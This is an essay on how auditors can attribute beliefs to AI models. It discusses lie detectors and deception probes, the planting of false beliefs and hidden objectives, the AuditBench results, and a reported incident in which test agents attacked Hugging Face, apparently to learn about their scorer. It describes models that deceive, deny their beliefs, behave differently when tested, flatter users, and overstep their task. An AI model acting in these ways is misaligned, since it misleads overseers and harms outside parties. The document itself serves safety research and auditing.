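*Telling FIBS* (2026) proposes looking for statements that a model knows to be false, regardless of its intentions. One of its criteria for belief is that the model has done well on training text that it could predict only by taking the claim to be true. Smith and colleagues think that known falsehoods should be easier to produce and study than strategic deception. But an auditor still has to establish what the model believes and decide whether false statements in fiction count. The approach could also miss a model that misleads with true statements. For example, a model could hide a crack in a bridge by truthfully saying that the bridge passed its last inspection, unless someone asked about cracks directly.

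Another proposal relies on the reasoning that many models write out before answering. If a model writes that it will mislead the user, its intent needs little interpretation. Smith and colleagues accept this as good evidence for current models, but a model could deceive without writing its plan down, and anyone labelling it from its reasoning would then count it as honest. A detector checked only against such labels might have learned to recognise open talk of deception rather than deception itself.

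Researchers can also train a model to hold a belief and deny it. They then have to check that the training produced a belief and not just a habit of giving certain answers, which is much the same problem as before. Studying agents in real tasks gives researchers more actions to examine, but also more possible explanations for each one. Finally, detectors developed on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues say that nobody can test this without clear examples of strategic deception, though they don't say it is false.

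Even perfect labels might not be enough to build a lie detector that reads a model's activations. Smith and colleagues imagine a program that looks up its replies in an enormous table. Some of the replies might look like clever lies, but nothing inside the program would distinguish them from the honest ones. Real models are nothing like this, but the detector does need different lies to have something in common inside the model.

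Cooney, Africa and Irving have given the fullest reply, by building models that keep a secret. They first examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 of their own. One believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows the answer and should deny knowing, then says it has no information about that.

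This largely meets Smith and colleagues' demands. The model uses the belief in a task other than answering questions about it, contradicts the belief when asked, and connects the use to the denial in its written reasoning. The evidence is weakest on the model's aim. The model denies its belief because it was trained to, and we can't say whether it has any goal that the user's ignorance would serve.

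Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors. One was a language model that read the tested model's written reasoning, and another used the probabilities of the tested model's answers to follow-up questions. The other two were deception probes, which are classifiers trained on activations to tell honest replies from dishonest ones. When models were instructed to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. When models were trained to lie, the language model that read the reasoning still scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. The typical accuracy of the other three detectors fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where guessing gives 0.50.

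They acknowledge the circularity. Confirming that a model secretly believes something already means detecting its lie, so they can test detectors only on liars that some method can catch. No such test can include a deceiver that no method catches, which would be the most worrying kind.

They conclude that today's detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, but may still be useful alongside other tools. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported a probe that caught at least 96 percent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest replies. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the published code and, after correcting it, found that the probe caught 73 percent of lies. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 replies are lies. The probe would catch 73 of them and also flag 99 honest replies. An investigator could then examine 172 replies instead of 10,000, but most of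 those 172 would be honest.

Smith and colleagues suggest a way to test detectors without labelling any lies. Two equally capable models play many rounds of a game that rewards bluffing, and one of them gets the detector. If that model wins well over half the rounds, the detector provides useful information. The game needs careful design. In Werewolf, for example, a detector could succeed by learning to recognise the werewolves, who have the most reason to lie, so the researchers would have to try it on other games too.

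## How an audit can limit what it assumes

An auditor has to assume something about a model to say what it believes, but she can choose her assumptions, write them down before the test, and keep them separate from what the test measures.

### Settling the terms before the test

A careful audit could have five steps:

1. Decide what counts as the believer. Then list the standards of rationality that the audit takes for granted (the norms held fixed) and those that it checks (the norms under test).
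2. Use one set of prompts to attribute beliefs and a different set to test them.
3. List the explanations that the audit will consider, and write down what each one predicts, before collecting any answers.
4. Compare the explanations on prompts that played no part in forming them.
5. Report the result together with the assumptions it depends on.

Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the traffic model draws obvious conclusions from its beliefs about bridges. She could assume that the model understands the questions and wants the freight to arrive safely. She could then use twenty prompts to find out which bridges it believes are closed, and another twenty to ask for routes that depend on the closures. If she also used the second set to decide what the model believed, she could explain away every failure as a missing belief.

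*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with the ape-language research of the 1960s and 1970s, and argues that studies of scheming often lack hypotheses and control conditions. A control for the traffic model might be the same conversation about a bridge with no crack. If the model sends lorries around that bridge too, its detours are weak evidence of what it believes about the crack.

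Listing the explanations in advance stops the auditor from inventing a new desire for each odd answer, so rationality remains a working hypothesis that the answers can count against. The auditor also has to choose prompts for which the explanations predict different answers. If they all predict the same answer, repeating the prompt won't show which explanation is right. Friedman and Duede call for "severe testing" across many contexts, and a test is severe if a wrong explanation would probably fail it.

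She can also check some assumptions by relaxing them. Smolin and Wilder assumed that one simple kind of curve connects a model's degree of belief with its chance of answering yes. When they tried a more flexible curve, the predictions got no better, so the simple curve probably left out little.

### Four explanations of three answers

This example and its numbers are invented. The auditor puts three requests to the traffic model in separate conversations. When an engineer asks whether the Mill Bridge is safe, the model says yes. When the auditor says that noise doesn't matter and asks for a lorry route, the model avoids the bridge. When she asks which of two bridges the city should repair first, it chooses the Mill Bridge.

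Before the test, she had listed four explanations:

- **Sincere, stable belief:** the model believes in every task that the bridge is safe, and says so.
- **Misreported belief:** it believes in every task that the bridge is unsafe, but tends to say otherwise.
- **Context-bound beliefs:** it takes the bridge to be safe when answering questions and unsafe when planning.
- **Response to a cue:** it has no view about the bridge, but has a habit of writing detours when a prompt mentions the bridge and a route.

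She had also written down how probable each explanation made each answer:

| Explanation | Says "safe" | Avoids the bridge | Repairs it first | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, stable belief | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.054 |
| Misreported belief | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.294 |
| Context-bound beliefs | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.448 |
| Response to a cue | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.200 |

Misreporting gets only 0.6 for the repair decision because a model that was hiding the crack might avoid drawing attention to the bridge. The cue explanation gets 0.5 for the two requests that don't mention a route, since a model with no view could respond either way.

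The last column multiplies the three probabilities, for example 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448. Multiplying is right only if, under each explanation, one answer doesn't make another more likely. Using separate conversations makes this more plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because a single quirk could affect both planning tasks.

Sincere, stable belief does worse than tossing a coin for each answer, which would give 0.125. Context-bound belief does best, but its lead over misreporting is only

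0.448 ÷ 0.294 ≈ 1.5.

If the auditor began with equal confidence in all four explanations, she should now give context-bound belief a probability of about 45 percent, misreporting 30 percent, the cue 20 percent and sincere belief 5 percent. The leading explanation is still more likely to be wrong than right. Its lead also depends on her estimates. If she had put the probability of the repair decision under misreporting at 0.9 instead of 0.6, the product for misreporting would have been 0.441, almost the same as the product for context-bound belief.

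She shouldn't choose between context-bound belief and misreporting on this evidence. She could report that, if the model understood the requests and a single believer was behind all three conversations, the answers fit context-bound belief slightly better than misreporting but establish neither. She can be more confident that the model's assurance of the bridge's safety is a poor guide to how it will plan. That is true under all three explanations other than sincere belief, and their combined probability is about 95 percent. The city can stop relying on those assurances without knowing which of the three is true.

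A fourth request might distinguish between the two leading explanations. The auditor could ask the model to plan a route and, in the same reply, tell the dispatcher why it chose that route. A model with context-bound beliefs would be using its planning information when it explained the route, so she might give it a 0.8 probability of mentioning the crack, compared with 0.2 for a model that was hiding it. The odds would then favor context-bound belief by about 6 to 1 if the reply mentions the crack, and misreporting by about 2.6 to 1 if it doesn't. She should decide beforehand what odds she needs, and require higher odds to accuse the model of lying than to recommend a closer look.

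An auditor who compares four explanations learns only which of the four does best, and the right one may not be among them. Friedman and Duede mention a case from research on Othello-GPT, in which researchers got very different results when they looked for "my" and "your" pieces instead of black and white ones. If even the best of the four explanations predicts new answers badly, the auditor needs to consider others.

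### Planting a belief on purpose

The auditor guessed her probabilities. She could improve them by giving the same requests to models that researchers had built to fit each explanation. This is one use for planted beliefs, which researchers try to train into a model so they can check attribution methods against them.

False beliefs are especially useful for this because a probe that detects only what is true, or what textbooks contain, will miss them. The original model serves as a control, since a good method should find the belief only after the training.

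In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted beliefs using synthetic document fine-tuning. They first described, in several paragraphs, a world where some false claim is true, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model then wrote documents that fitted this description, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks. The researchers trained a second model to predict 40,000 of these documents, each starting with a special tag, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tag and the web pages, the model brought up the claim too often in unrelated conversations.

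They planted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and tested in three ways how deeply the model believed them. First, they tested whether it used the claim in other tasks. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Second, they tested whether the belief withstood pressure. They told the model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Third, they used truth probes to see whether the model represented the claim in the same way as things it had learned normally.

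The training's success depended mainly on how plausible the claim was. When a claim was conceivable, such as that a certain golfer turned down a move to a rival league, the model usually used it in new tasks and defended it in debate. Longer reasoning made little difference. A Qwen model that had learned the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F discussed the common advice of 350°F in its reasoning but still settled on 450°F.

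Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were much more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but it could recognise the law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text stating it. This looks like fragmentation, since the model used one law for calculating and another for criticising. If the researchers had given it only physics problems, they would have concluded that it believed the inverse cube law.

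Slocum and colleagues also tried putting the false claim in a persuasive system prompt. The model used the claim widely, but often abandoned it under pressure. A method that edits a model's weights directly did poorly on nearly every test.

The probes gave mixed results. Ordinary truth probes classed as true most of the claims that the researchers had planted with synthetic documents, but not the most absurd ones. The researchers then trained stricter probes on a smaller model to separate false planted claims from true statements. These caught most of the false claims, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. The model may still believe a claim that a probe can pick out. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probes may have detected a trace of the documents'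 style.

### Does planting a belief settle what the model believes?

Smith and colleagues point out that checking whether training planted a belief raises the same problem as any other attribution, so researchers can't treat a planted belief as a known answer.

The checks also presuppose norms of rationality. Slocum and colleagues count a belief as deeper if the model draws consequences from it and keeps it when challenged. If researchers discard every model that fails these checks, they will be left only with models whose beliefs are well connected, and an attribution method that works on those may not work on models with fragmented beliefs. Discarding the gravity model would therefore be a mistake. Although it would be a poor example of a planted belief, it would be a good test for a method that is supposed to detect fragmentation.

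Resistance to challenge is also an awkward standard, because a rational believer should give way to good evidence, though not to mere insistence. A model that never gives way may be dogmatic. A fairer test would challenge the model equally hard about the planted claim and about something it learned normally, then compare the results.

Planting a belief in a model avoids part of the problem, because researchers know what the training documents contained, can vary them, and can compare the model before and after training on them. Nobody has comparable knowledge of where most of a model's ordinary beliefs came from.

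They can lose this advantage if they train a model on the same behaviour they use as evidence. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. When the original model went along with such a claim, it almost always said that the claim came from the prompt, which looks more like acceptance than belief. Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, each following a prompt that stated the fact. They then tested it on new claims and counted how often it acted on a claim without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, this rose from 9 percent for the original model to 86 percent after training on 10,000 facts.

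In a further round of training, they rewarded the model for acting on the claim and never mentioning where it came from. This raised the score on some tests but, as they acknowledge, made it harder to trust. The model may only have learned not to mention the prompt. They therefore also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in its activations while it answered. They found little sign that the model internally treated the claims as false. This is better evidence than the model's failure to mention the prompt, because they hadn't trained it on that measure.

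Researchers also plant hidden aims and habits in models to test whole audits. Sutradhar and Roger cite one such test, a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and others on auditing a model for a hidden objective. One technique from that study makes the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's reply. The model may then reveal what it has learned to hide when writing as the assistant. An auditor who uses this technique has to say which persona she takes to be the believer, because she can't assume that what the model writes as the user is the assistant's secret opinion.

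Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*, building 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a particular country. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from sample conversations in which an assistant displayed it. All were then trained not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding.

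With ordinary chat alone, the investigator made at least one correct guess in 35.5 percent of investigations. Making the model write the user's messages did not help by itself, but the success rate rose to 53.2 percent when another model generated many different prompts for this technique. The best tool had the model continue pieces of raw text, again with prompts from another model, and reached 58 percent. It succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models trained on documents. The improvement over ordinary chat was modest for models trained on conversations, and it largely disappeared after the stronger of two kinds of training against confession.

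A method's success therefore depends heavily on how researchers planted the belief or aim it is meant to detect. A high score on models trained with synthetic documents is weak evidence that the method would detect a belief or aim that a model acquired another way. An audit report should list which kinds of planted cases the method has passed and which it has failed.

### What did OpenAI's agents want?

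In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand the automated scorer that would mark their work, rather than to steal answers.

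Most of the evidence comes from the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked. The investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time and label each agent's motives, with no limit on the number of labels. It labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. Most agents received both labels, so these figures hardly separate the two motives. When the model had to pick a primary motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent of agents and solutions or records for about 30 percent. Wijk and colleagues warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that they didn't have time to inspect the labels in detail.

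Other evidence supports their conclusion. Many agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for a legitimate solution. They also believed that the scorer would read the records of their work for signs of cheating. No scorer did this, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting answers they had already worked out. Attributing this false belief to the agents makes sense of their interest in the scorer, which would be baffling if we insisted that their beliefs were true. We can also see where they got the belief, because they had read a paper about the test. This fits Lewis's version of charity, which allows for understandable mistakes.

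The investigators had to assume that the agents met two norms. The first was that the agents' written reasoning expressed what guided them. Some evidence supports this. The agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside the task, and a search of about 1,300 records found no agent planning to manipulate its own reasoning to fool the scorer. The second was that the agents acted in ways that suited their aims. This holds only loosely, because many had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful. An interpreter who attributed a sensible plan to each of them would overstate their rationality.

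The investigators also relied on another interpreter, GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they worry that it gave them an "overly charitable picture" of the agents' reasoning and deception. In one case, an agent had described a harmful code change in innocent terms, and Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident were running on Sol, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had lied in its analysis.

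A response to a cue could explain part of what happened. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had previously been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. Some may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. Sol's labels include an assignment from another agent in 25 of the 100 cases. The investigation did not cover whether the training had this effect.

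The natural next step would have been to run an isolated copy of the test and truthfully tell some agents that nothing would read the records of their work. If those agents lost interest in the scorer, this would support the motive Wijk and colleagues describe. If they joined in whenever other agents asked, a trained habit of collaboration would look more important. But the investigators couldn't question the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use.

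If the agents' written reasoning was a fair guide to their aims, there is good evidence that many of them wanted to know about the scorer. The evidence that they cared more about this than about finding answers is weaker, because it depends heavily on labels that one AI system gave to others and that nobody checked in detail.

### When behaviour is enough

Hugging Face could lock the agents out without knowing what they wanted. Many decisions about AI systems are like this. Smith and colleagues give the example of chatbots that flatter vulnerable users and reinforce their delusions. A company can count how often its chatbot does this, change the training, and count again without knowing whether the chatbot believes its own flattery.

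They mention two other tests that avoid questions about belief. One is to look for false statements, whether or not the model believes them. The other is to vary how obvious it is that the model is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Similarly, Sutradhar and Roger give a model false information about its own situation and measure only whether its behaviour changes. They don't claim that the model believes the information, because it may just be going along with what it was told.

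The city could choose 100 bridges, ask the traffic model whether each is safe, request a route near each one, and count how often the answer and the route disagree. This requires a rule for what counts as disagreement, but no theory of what the model believes. If the answer and the route disagree for 30 bridges, the city has enough reason not to rely on the model's spoken answers.

But the city wouldn't know how to fix the model. If the model lacks the inspection reports, putting them in the prompt should help. If it is hiding the cracks, the same change might only help it hide them more consistently, and the number of mismatches could fall because the model had started sending lorries over cracked bridges.

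Behavioural tests are also less informative about situations that nobody has tried. Smith and colleagues worry most about a model that behaves well because it knows it is being tested. If the auditor makes the test more obvious and the model's behaviour changes, she has found a problem without attributing any belief. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may be reliable, or it may have recognised both versions as tests. To tell which, she has to ask what the model believed about its situation.
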